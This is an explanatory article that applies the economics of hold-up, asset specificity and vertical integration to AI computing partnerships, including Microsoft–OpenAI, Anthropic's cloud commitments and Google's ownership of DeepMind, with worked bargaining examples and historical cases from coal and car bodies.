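# Asset specificity, hold-up and vertical integration in AI compute partnerships

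## How specialised computing investments create hold-up

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train and run them on many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Developers can buy this equipment, but most rent it from cloud providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Developers and providers usually have other ties as well. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, based on the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 for its stock-market listing, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply the company with capacity, have invested in it, compete with it and buy its models. *Where Dependence Sits* (Werner, 2026) describes a similar mixture of roles between Microsoft and OpenAI.

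Economists studied this sort of dependence long before AI, mostly in coal, cars and oil. Their central concern is hold-up, which happens when one firm makes an investment that is worth much less outside its relationship with another firm, and the other firm uses this to extract better terms. A firm that expects hold-up may not invest at all. The two firms can protect themselves by signing a long-term contract before either spends money. Or one firm can own both stages of production, which economists call vertical integration. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips and owns the AI developer DeepMind.

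The choice between contract and ownership depends largely on asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value when its owner moves it to another use or partner. Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, built a theory of the firm around this idea. In his theory, as summarised in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the prize, *Economic Governance* (2009), firms buy in the market when many similar partners are available. They bring a transaction inside the firm when the assets are valuable only to particular partners, especially if a good contract would be hard to write.

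### Quasi-rents and incomplete contracts

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain hold-up with a printing press. An owner installs a press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and $4,000 a day to pay for, so the owner just breaks even. The press would earn only $1,000 a day elsewhere. The publisher's payment leaves $4,000 a day after running costs, which is $3,000 more. This excess is the quasi-rent, the amount an asset earns in its present use above what it would earn in its next best use.

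The publisher cannot always take the whole quasi-rent. If a second publisher would pay $3,500 a day for the press where it stands, the first can push the price down only to about that figure, gaining $2,000 a day. Without a second publisher, the full $3,000 a day is at risk.

Hold-up does not require a monopoly in the usual sense. Many press owners may have competed for the job, and the publisher gains power over the winner only after the press is installed. The owner has some power too, because a newspaper has to print on time and the owner can claim a breakdown and ask for more money. *Transaction-Cost Economics* (Williamson, 1979) stresses this mutual dependence. The supplier cannot easily sell specialised output to anyone else, and the buyer cannot easily get it from another supplier.

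A complete contract would solve the problem by fixing what each party must do in every future circumstance. Real long-term contracts are incomplete, and Williamson gives several reasons: the parties cannot foresee everything, the right response even to a foreseen event often becomes clear only when the event arrives, and the parties may disagree about which event has occurred. Enforcement is also a problem because, as Klein and colleagues point out, a party can threaten the other with the delay of a lawsuit even when it would lose in court.

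Reputation helps prevent hold-up because a firm that expects enough profit from future orders will not cheat on the present one. But that future profit has to exceed what the firm could gain by cheating now, so Klein and colleagues expect relying on reputation to become more expensive as quasi-rents grow. They assume that the costs of running a larger firm do not grow in the same way, and therefore predict that common ownership becomes more likely as assets become more specific.

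### A cluster that nobody builds

Take a cloud company that can build a cluster, a large group of linked chips, for 100 (the unit does not matter). An AI developer would get 150 of value from it and has no other supplier, so building it would create a gain of 50. Suppose the two sides bargain over the price only after construction, and let *s* be what the cluster would earn in its next best use. If the talks fail, the cloud company gets *s* and the developer gets nothing. Agreement is therefore worth 150 − *s* to the two of them together, and an equal split gives a price of

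*s* + (150 − *s*)/2 = (150 + *s*)/2.

The formula does not include the construction cost because that money has already been spent by then. With *s* = 40, the price is 95. The cloud company foresees a loss of 5 and does not build, although the cluster is worth far more than it costs. With *s* = 80, the price is 115 and the company builds. It breaks even at *s* = 50.

The result depends heavily on the equal split. At *s* = 40, the cloud company would go ahead if it could count on about 55% of the joint gain instead of 50%. The problem also disappears if the two sides can agree beforehand on an enforceable price between 100 and 150. Real contracts approximate this with minimum payments and exclusivity clauses.

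Caffarra, Kalmus and colleagues (2015) argue in *The “Hold-Up” Problem in Vertically-Related Industries* that hold-up gets worse as more of the cost becomes sunk before the parties can make an enforceable agreement. It eases when the investor can build in stages, when the other side must invest too, and when the two expect to deal with each other repeatedly. The broadcaster Sky commissioned the report for a dispute over splitting up the telecoms company BT, so its general preference for contracts over integration deserves some caution, but the conditions follow from the same bargaining logic as the example.

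A supplier can also hold up a developer. Suppose a developer has rewritten its software for one supplier's chips. A rival offers equivalent capacity at 100, but switching would cost the developer 30 in engineering time and lost performance. The current supplier can then charge up to 130 before the developer gains by leaving, so the switching cost limits the overcharge to 30.

A developer that expects hold-up will tune its software less closely to the chips, or pay for a second supplier it would not otherwise need. Klein and colleagues count such precautions as a real loss because standby facilities and second-best equipment use up resources, whereas an overcharge only moves money from one firm to another.

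### What ownership changes

Grossman and Hart (1986) argue in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that anyone who claims common ownership cures hold-up must explain why a self-interested supplier would behave any better as a self-interested employee.

Grossman and Hart distinguish the specific rights listed in a contract from residual rights, which belong to the owner of an asset and cover everything the contract leaves open. If a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies and then wants another print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print it. In their model, two managers sign a contract, make investments that no contract can describe, and later bargain over the decisions the contract left open. Williamson worried about the cost of haggling at this stage, but Grossman and Hart find a loss even when they assume that haggling costs nothing and always ends in the efficient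 decision. The owner gets more of the gain because the owner can refuse. The other manager expects this and invests less from the start.

Suppose the developer could spend 10 on software that makes the cluster worth 16 more to itself but no more to anyone else. If the cloud company owns the cluster, the price rises by 8, so the developer would keep only 8 of the gain and does not write the software. If the developer owns the cluster, it keeps all 16 and writes the software.

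Suppose the cloud company could spend 10 on better cooling, which adds 16 to the cluster's value for any user. If it owns the cluster, it collects the full 16, because the developer's valuation and *s* both rise. If it runs a cluster that the developer owns, it has to bargain for a share, and an equal split gives it at most 8, less than the 10 it spent. A change of owner therefore encourages one side's investment and discourages the other's. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences summarises the result, with caveats, as a rule of thumb that the owner should be the party whose investment matters most and is hardest to write into a contract.

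Integration has other drawbacks. Grossman and Hart note that an owner cannot credibly promise to interfere only when it helps, because residual rights are the ones nobody could list in advance. *The asset specificity dilemma and emergence of general purpose technologies* (Harada, 2026) adds a dynamic drawback. In its model, specialised know-how becomes useful to other industries once a firm has accumulated enough of it, but a firm that integrates too early in order to protect its investment may never accumulate enough. The result is purely theoretical, but it suggests that an asset's specificity is not fixed.

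### Where computing assets are specific

Williamson's 1979 article covers specific investments in location, equipment and people's skills. Later literature adds capacity built for one customer and investments whose value depends on timing. All five types occur in AI computing, but they put different parties at risk.

Location matters because nobody can move land, buildings or a grid connection. Anthropic has begun to lease data centres from partners who secure the real estate and the power, and Forlini puts its rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Buildings and power lines last much longer than that, so the partners carry the risk at renewal. But a site with power suits almost any tenant that needs to run chips. Because it is tied more to a type of work than to one tenant, it is a safer investment than, say, a coal mine with one power station next door.

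AI chips differ in how many customers can use them. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are general-purpose AI chips that many companies buy and know how to program. Google and Amazon have designed their own alternatives, called tensor processing units (TPUs) and Trainium respectively. A hall full of Trainium chips is useful only to customers whose software runs on them, so Amazon takes a risk when it installs them for one large customer.

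But Amazon and Google can also use their chips in-house. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". This risk to Anthropic also protects the suppliers, because a cloud company with high internal demand for its own chips has a high *s*, and a developer gains little leverage over it by threatening to walk away.

As for skills, Williamson borrows an example from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who saw a Hungarian factory run an imported machine for blowing lamp bulbs for a year without producing a single flawless bulb, although an identical machine was working well in Germany. Engineers who know how to get the most out of one company's chips have similar practical knowledge. The developer pays for them to learn it, and loses much of the value of that learning if the developer changes supplier or the engineers leave.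 The loss is probably smallest for Nvidia's tools, because so many employers use them.

Computing capacity built for one customer can be specific to that customer because of its scale, even when every chip is standard. In April 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity (Anthropic, 2026). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If Anthropic dropped out, few other customers could use that much capacity at once, and whoever had paid for the chips would have to find several smaller customers or cut the price.

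Suppliers with capacity ready have power over customers that cannot wait. Klein and colleagues observed that newspaper publishers usually own their presses and book publishers usually do not. A book publisher can wait for a press elsewhere in the country, but a newspaper publisher has to print tomorrow's paper on time. AI developers in a shortage are more like newspaper publishers. The TPU capacity in Anthropic's April agreement comes online from 2027, almost nine months after signing at the earliest. A major supplier would know that a developer that lost its capacity could face a similar wait while competitors kept training.

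### Moving a model between chips

Developers can do the most about the exposure that comes from their software. Moving a model from Nvidia GPUs to TPUs or Trainium can leave its mathematics unchanged, but engineers have to compile it with different tools and rewrite the hand-tuned routines that do much of the arithmetic. They also have to rework how the model is divided among chips, because the memory and network links differ, and check that training still behaves as it did.

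Werner, writing for the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, says that the move takes significant engineering effort and may reduce performance somewhat, and that the problem is milder for inference, the running of a finished model. Werner gives no figures, so it is hard to tell whether the switching cost in the example above should be 30 or 3. The article's more useful point is that two willing companies can quickly rewrite a contract, but they cannot remove technical constraints, such as those imposed by a compiler, by agreeing to new terms.

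Anthropic has spent heavily to keep this cost down. According to its April announcement, it trains and runs its Claude models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and assigns each job to the chips that suit it best. Forlini reports that the October prospectus describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that spreads work across these chips and AMD GPUs. The software took years of significant investment to build. The company says it lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier.

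In the example, the software lowers the cost of moving a job from 30. If it falls to 5, the present supplier can charge at most 105, and Anthropic benefits even if it never moves anything. This is strong evidence that a developer can make itself less dependent on a supplier, though the description comes from a company that has shares to sell and so has a reason to present itself well. It is also evidence that portability is expensive, since a firm would not spend years on it if models were easy to move. The software can only send work to capacity that Anthropic already has, so when every chip is busy, being able to run on four kinds gives Anthropic little bargaining power.

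Chip owners are protected when computing is scarce, because they can rent their chips to someone else. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI. The deals cover Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX owns. If the owner of one AI developer can rent GPUs to another on this scale, the GPUs' value does not depend on a single user, and *s* is high.

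However, these deals date from a period of intense competition for chips. If demand for AI fell, *s* would fall for every owner at once, just when developers would most want to renegotiate their prices. A cluster that looks like the *s* = 80 case when the cloud company orders it could be an *s* = 40 case three years later.

### Evidence from coal and car bodies

The best-known statistical evidence on specificity comes from the coal industry. In *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, Joskow (1987) examined 277 contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities, and found that the parties made longer commitments where specific investments mattered more. Because coal is expensive to transport, power stations at the mouth of a mine had one obvious supplier, and they had longer contracts than stations that could choose among several. The Royal Swedish Academy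 of Sciences notes that, in extreme cases, contracts ran for up to fifty years, or one firm owned both the mine and the power station.

Later work mostly supports this. Kozhevnikova and Lange, in *Determinants of Contract Duration*, studied 1,914 coal contracts and found that they were longer at mine-mouth plants and for larger quantities, and shorter where spot markets had opened up. The average contract shrank from around 14 years in the early 1980s to 8 in the 1990s, according to *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution*. Railway deregulation had brought more mines within reach, and after a 1990 clean-air law, many power stations also learned to blend or switch between different coals. Anthropic's routing software is much the same kind of investment, and if the parallel holds, developers with portable software should need shorter contracts.

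However, Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001) found that mines in Wyoming's Powder River Basin with more capacity dedicated to one buyer had shorter contracts, the opposite of the prediction. Fear of price swings also affects contract length. *Research shows risk aversion determines coal contracting behavior of US power plants* reports Jha's finding that power stations facing more uncertain spot prices signed longer contracts. A long computing contract could likewise be insurance against a shortage rather than a response to fear of hold-up.

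Exposure to hold-up does not always lead to exploitation. Crocker and Masten (1996) review studies of American cable television, where a town depends on one operator once the cables are laid. All but 7 of 3,516 communities renewed with their existing operator, which suggests strong lock-in. Yet one of the studies found that operators seldom reneged on their terms, and attributed this to reputation, penalty clauses and the towns' own bargaining power.

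The most famous case is General Motors and Fisher Body, though economists still disagree about what happened. Klein and colleagues write that cars were changing from open wooden bodies to closed metal ones, which required specialised stamping machines. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher. This protected Fisher's investment but left General Motors open to overcharging, so the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6% and capped it at what other carmakers paid for similar bodies.

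Demand for closed cars then rose sharply. General Motors came to think the price was too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' own. By 1924 General Motors found the arrangement intolerable, and in 1926 it bought the rest of Fisher.

Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article on why firms exist started this literature, rejected the hold-up explanation. Caffarra and colleagues recount that he considered hold-up during a 1932 visit to the United States, but conversations with managers persuaded him that contracts could usually handle it. He left it out of the 1937 article and later objected to the prominence other economists gave it. In a 2000 article on the Fisher acquisition, he denied that any hold-up had taken place. Klein, however, had written in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988) that he had always considered the 1978 paper an extension of Coase's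 work.

Some of the details favour Coase. General Motors had already bought 60% of Fisher in 1919, although Klein and colleagues maintain that the Fisher brothers kept control. *Contracting on time*, drawing on Coase, reports that the deal gave the brothers half of the voting rights for five years. That period ended in 1924, when General Motors began negotiating for the remaining shares. The expiry of the voting arrangement explains the timing of the merger at least as well as a quarrel over prices does. The coal contracts are much better evidence than the Fisher case that specificity shapes how firms deal with each other.

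## How the Microsoft–OpenAI and Anthropic contracts divide the risk

AI developers and cloud companies protect themselves with long terms and minimum purchases, much as coal mines and power stations did. They also use exclusivity, shares in the customer and licences to its technology. Each safeguard protects one side's investment, but most leave the other side more exposed.

### From exclusivity to a purchase commitment

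Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. It made a larger investment in January 2023 and remained the exclusive provider. By April 2026 Microsoft had invested a total of $13 billion, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026).

Exclusivity protected Microsoft's spending on data centres, because OpenAI could not move its work to another provider once they were finished. But it left OpenAI dependent on how fast Microsoft chose to build. General Motors had accepted a similar risk when it promised to buy its closed car bodies from Fisher.

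In January 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI replaced exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal, which gave Microsoft the first chance to supply that capacity. Microsoft (2025) announced that in return OpenAI had made "a new, large Azure commitment". Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. GeekWire reported that the change cleared the way for Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and others. A right of first refusal is weaker than exclusivity, but it can still deter other suppliers, because a rival has to spend money planning a data centre before it can make an offer, and Microsoft could then take the business.

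OpenAI then wanted to become a for-profit company, and negotiated a new agreement with Microsoft in October 2025. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal (OpenAI, 2025). After the conversion, Microsoft's stake was about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. It had been 32.5% before recent funding rounds, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI restructure partnership with new governance framework*.

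OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services gave Microsoft much of the protection that exclusivity had provided. Microsoft had less need for the first right to supply every new data centre if OpenAI had already agreed to fill the ones Microsoft was building. OpenAI could now buy from other providers, but it took on the risk that it would not need all the Azure capacity it had agreed to buy.

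### The AGI clause

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology protects a different investment. Microsoft has built products such as Copilot on OpenAI's models, and those products would be at risk if OpenAI could withdraw the models. The disadvantage for OpenAI is that its largest supplier can use OpenAI's technology to compete with it.

Under the earlier terms, Microsoft would lose important rights once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people. Until October 2025, OpenAI's board alone could decide when that had happened.

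The clause is an example of an incomplete contract. In 2019 nobody could specify what AGI would look like, what it would earn or how the two companies should share the earnings. They tied valuable rights to this vague term and let OpenAI's board interpret it. The board could benefit from this power without using it, because Microsoft had to invest knowing that the board might declare AGI. A court would have struggled to settle a dispute, because experts can examine the same model and disagree about whether it is AGI.

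The October 2025 agreement gave an independent panel of experts the final decision on whether AGI had been reached, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports. It also extended Microsoft's licence for models and products to 2032, including models developed after AGI. But OpenAI still had to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, so a great deal of money still depended on the definition.

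In April 2026 the companies replaced that condition with an end date and a cap, both of which an accountant can check. According to OpenAI (2026), the payments now run through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Foley concludes that the AGI clause is gone. That is clearly true for the revenue share, but less certain for OpenAI's confidential research methods. According to Lockwood, the October terms let Microsoft use these methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's April announcement does not mention the methods.

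### Amazon's offer and the April 2026 terms

The April agreement followed an offer from Amazon. In February 2026, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI said it planned to buy two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon Web Services would also become the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal, Foley writes, but took no legal action.

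Two months later Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue it earned from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them.

The three renegotiations resemble hold-up in that the terms changed after Microsoft had spent the money and OpenAI had found another rich partner. But in a plain case of hold-up, one side pays more and gets only what the original contract had already promised. Microsoft received Azure purchases in both 2025 agreements and relief from revenue-share payments in 2026. Renegotiation could have made both sides better off, because the 2019 terms suited a research lab and OpenAI had since become a company that wanted to buy from several clouds.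 The announcements do not put a value on each concession, so outsiders cannot tell who came out ahead.

Reports of another revision in July 2026 seem mistaken. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described a new agreement on 28 July, but all its terms match the April announcement.

OpenAI used its new freedom again in October, when it announced that its models were coming to Google Cloud. Google had opened an invite-only preview, which customers could not use for live products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) is therefore slightly premature.

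Microsoft depends on OpenAI too. In early 2026 it reported a backlog of $625 billion in cloud orders that had been signed but not yet recognized as revenue. OpenAI accounted for 45% of it, or about $280 billion. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would have to find other customers for a large amount of capacity, which gives OpenAI some bargaining power over a much larger company.

### What shares in the customer achieve

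Owning part of a developer gives a supplier a reason to treat it well, though not a very strong one. If Microsoft overcharged OpenAI by $100, Microsoft would bear $27 of the loss through its 27% stake and still come out $73 ahead. A supplier with a 12% stake would come out $88 ahead.

Shares do more to discourage serious damage. Suppose a supplier could gain $50 by diverting chips worth $500 to the developer. If it owned 12% of the developer, its shares would lose $60 in value, so it should leave the chips where they are.

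Amazon has accepted a 12% limit on its stake in Anthropic, and Google a limit of 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own cap, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), so the caps protect Anthropic less than they appear to. The voting rules matter more. The holders of Anthropic's non-voting shares are primarily strategic business partners, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company belonging to the founders gets 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake can elect most of the directors. Amazon and Google have therefore bought a share of the profits without the residual rights of control that Grossman and Hart considered so important.

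Amazon still has a lot to lose if Anthropic fails. It values its Anthropic shares and convertible loans at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon (Cape Fear Advisors, *Adding it Up*, 2026).

### Anthropic's minimum payments

Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus and its later amendments give an unusually full account of its computing contracts. The table combines details from Zinner with updated figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

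| Supplier | Amount | Period | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | As above, but Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
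| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period |
| Google and others, for more TPUs | Estimated $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payment depends on delivery, deployment and price |

The minimums for the three big clouds add up to $276.2 billion. Published totals are larger because they count other things. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $389.9 billion, which is the full SpaceX amount plus the three clouds' minimums as of October (Google's was still $114.5 billion). Its $475 billion figure also covers smaller cloud companies, and its $750 billion figure includes leased chips. By 10 November the prospectus showed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with payments stretching to 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion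 Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

Minimum payments protect the cloud company's investment, much as a price agreed in advance would have in the cluster example. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference.

In return, Anthropic takes on the risk of weak demand, and it can pass little of that risk on to its customers. Kahn reports that many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It has been offering discounts to business customers who accept multi-year minimums of their own.

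Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company must order capacity years before it knows what the capacity will earn. If it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects.

Minimums also weaken the protection that Anthropic gets from using several suppliers. Its software lets it move work from Google's chips to Amazon's, but doing so doesn't reduce what it owes Google while it is below the Google minimum. Sean calculates that the three minimums average about $34 billion a year. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs in the third quarter of 2026 were $9.9 billion, or about $39 billion at an annual rate. If its spending stopped growing, it could therefore move little of that spending to a better supplier. For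 now its spending is growing very fast, so it can still choose where to place new work.

The restrictions on leaving also limit the customer's protection against poor quality, because a supplier that provides mediocre service without committing a serious breach still gets its minimum payment. Anthropic's right to cancel undelivered Microsoft capacity covers delay, which is easier to prove than poor quality. That right could be useful, since Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late.

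Anthropic also depends on cloud companies for sales. Their marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). A cloud supplier in a dispute with Anthropic could make it harder for Anthropic to get chips and for customers to buy Anthropic's models.

### Investment in instalments

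Google and Amazon have also promised to invest more in Anthropic if it meets certain conditions. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under a March 2026 agreement and offered up to $20 billion more through 2030, depending on conditions in certain computing contracts and on revenue targets. If Anthropic misses a target, Google can defer the money tied to it. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares under an April agreement and promised up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

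Caffarra and colleagues list payment in instalments among the conditions that ease hold-up, because the investor never has everything at stake at once. Instalments protect Google and Amazon here, but Anthropic could lose access to money when it most needs it, since a fall in revenue would make the minimum payments harder to meet and could also delay Google's investment. Amazon's investment is tied to milestones, so if capacity arrives late through Amazon's own fault, Anthropic could in principle wait longer for both the chips and the money, unless the contract covers such delays.

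The chip company Broadcom has also agreed to lend. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of chip rent by issuing notes to Broadcom. The notes carry 9% interest and never pay out cash. Broadcom ensures that the money goes into its own equipment, but it bears a large loss if Anthropic cannot repay.

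### The SpaceX contracts

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are much looser. Their initial lock-in periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, so the notice period would then cost it a little over $9 billion.

This freedom leaves both sides exposed. SpaceX could take back its chips for its own models, or threaten to do so unless Anthropic paid more. Anthropic could leave if computing became cheaper. That would be a big loss for SpaceX, because Cape Fear Advisors calculates that a year of Anthropic's payments equals about 63% of SpaceX's revenue. The equivalent figures are 4.1% for Google's parent Alphabet, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon.

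Short commitments are also expensive. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, and said it cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. SpaceX may account for much of this spending. The prospectus SpaceX published in May, which Willison (2026) quotes, put Anthropic's fee at $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter.

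### Scarcity, cash and anchor customers

Most of these terms would make sense even if nobody worried about hold-up. Scarcity is probably the main reason Anthropic signed so much so quickly. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes the company scrambling for capacity after demand for its products surprised it. The premium on short-term computing is also evidence of scarcity. But scarcity does not explain why suppliers insist on minimum payments, since an owner of scarce chips can easily find another customer. The minimums make sense if suppliers fear that the shortage will end before the chips have paid for themselves. In that case, they protect suppliers as much from an honest customer that no longer needs the capacity as from an opportunistic one.

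A shortage of cash explains the financing better than it explains the minimums. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing, so it needed investors, and suppliers with large profits were willing to invest. By the end of September 2026, it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It still increased its commitment to Google in October. However, it had agreed to the Google, Amazon and Broadcom financing in March and April, before much of that money arrived.

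Suppliers also want an anchor customer, one large and reliable enough to justify a new site or chip. Amazon's deal with OpenAI fits this explanation well, because Amazon planned to invest $50 billion and OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's own chips. Amazon's capacity milestones for Anthropic also fit. But this explanation overlaps with the hold-up explanation, because a supplier needs an anchor customer most when it would struggle to fill the site without one.

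The best test is to compare Anthropic's contract with Microsoft, which is binding until 2033, with its SpaceX contract, which is cancellable from early 2027. The type of chip cannot explain the difference, because both suppliers provide Nvidia GPUs, which many other companies could use. Dependence on Anthropic's money cannot explain it either, because SpaceX depends on it far more and has the weaker guarantee. Hold-up theory suggests that the difference arises because Microsoft has to provide new capacity in stages and wants a guarantee before it commits the money, whereas SpaceX is renting out space in data centres that it also uses to train its own models.

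This is only one comparison, and SpaceX may simply have wanted its chips back at short notice. It also doesn't show that any supplier has exploited Anthropic. Price increases after Anthropic had become dependent would be the best evidence of that, but the chip prices are redacted in the published contracts.

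## When companies own the lab, the chips or the data centres

Google is the most vertically integrated of the large AI companies. It designs its own chips, runs them in its own data centres and owns the lab that trains its models, although it develops the chips with Broadcom and pays outside factories to make them.

Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, for a reported £400 million in January 2014, at about the time it began work on the TPU. Amir Salek, who joined Google in 2013, built its custom chip team and delivered the first seven generations of the TPU, according to 新智元's *谷歌TPU之父，被Anthropic连夜挖走了* (2026), which describes the chip as Google's escape from Nvidia. In a 2017 paper, Google's engineers instead gave a reason that concerned cost and had little to do with a supplier reopening its terms. They had calculated in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes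 a day, Google would have to double its data centres to meet the demand with ordinary processors.

The purchase gave DeepMind an owner willing to fund years of losses. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. But DeepMind's leaders also wanted independence, and spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without an agreement. DeepMind could not threaten to move to another cloud company, as an independent lab could have, because Google owned it and so held what Grossman and Hart call the residual rights.

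In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. Google trained the first Gemini models on TPUs and released them that December.

### Sharing chips inside one company

Common ownership removes the bargaining over price. In the earlier example, the cloud company expected to get less for the cluster than it would cost, so it did not build it. If one company owned both the cluster and the lab, the payment would only move money between two departments, and the company would build the cluster. DeepMind's engineers can also write software that suits only TPUs without worrying that another firm will charge them more later.

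But Google still has to decide who gets the chips when there are too few, and DeepMind cannot sue its parent over a late delivery. 博阳 (2026), in *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸*, reports the view of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that the Gemini team and Google Cloud had long fought over computing quotas and that Google Cloud had won by August 2026. Two months later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave nearly the opposite account, saying that DeepMind's frontier research has first claim on capacity even though this can limit Google Cloud's sales in the short run (EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026)).

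Both accounts could be true if Google sets aside a fixed amount for research and lets Google Cloud have most of the growth, but outsiders cannot check whether it does. SemiAnalysis also gave Google almost no chance of regaining the lead in AI models, which looks too pessimistic now that Gemini 4 is among the strongest public models.

Mistakes in dividing up the chips are slow to correct, because Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead. Shortages can also affect outside customers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* that Google limited Meta's use of Gemini in June 2026 because it lacked capacity, and that Meta told its staff to use the model sparingly.

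Ownership can also weaken incentives, since an employee usually keeps much less of the gain from a good idea than a founder does. Google owns its chips and code but not what its researchers know. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, who had started the TPU programme, left to found a new lab, and three other senior researchers also left. Demis Hassabis stopped running DeepMind from day to day and became its chairman. SemiAnalysis describes a pattern in which researchers leave Google, raise billions from investors (including Google's own venture fund) and spend the money renting Nvidia GPUs from Google Cloud. People leave large companies for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence about incentives. It does show that Google's former staff can become its customers even when Google owns the whole chain.

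### What TPU sales show about specificity

Google sells TPU capacity to Anthropic, which competes directly with DeepMind. It would have a stronger reason to own DeepMind if no other customer could use the chips. In July 2026 Google also started selling TPUs for customers to install on their own premises, though it kept most of its chips for itself, according to Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. In October OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments are tied to TPUs.

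So TPUs are specific to a set of software tools and to the engineers who know them, but not to Google's own lab. In the cluster example's terms, *s* is high. Google could fill its data centres without owning DeepMind, so fear of hold-up doesn't explain well why it keeps both. The sales also mean that every chip DeepMind uses costs Google whatever Anthropic or OpenAI would have paid for it.

The sales do not show that moving to TPUs is cheap, because during a shortage customers will accept chips they would otherwise avoid. OpenAI's plan is stronger evidence, because the company built its early models on Nvidia GPUs, but it is still only a plan.

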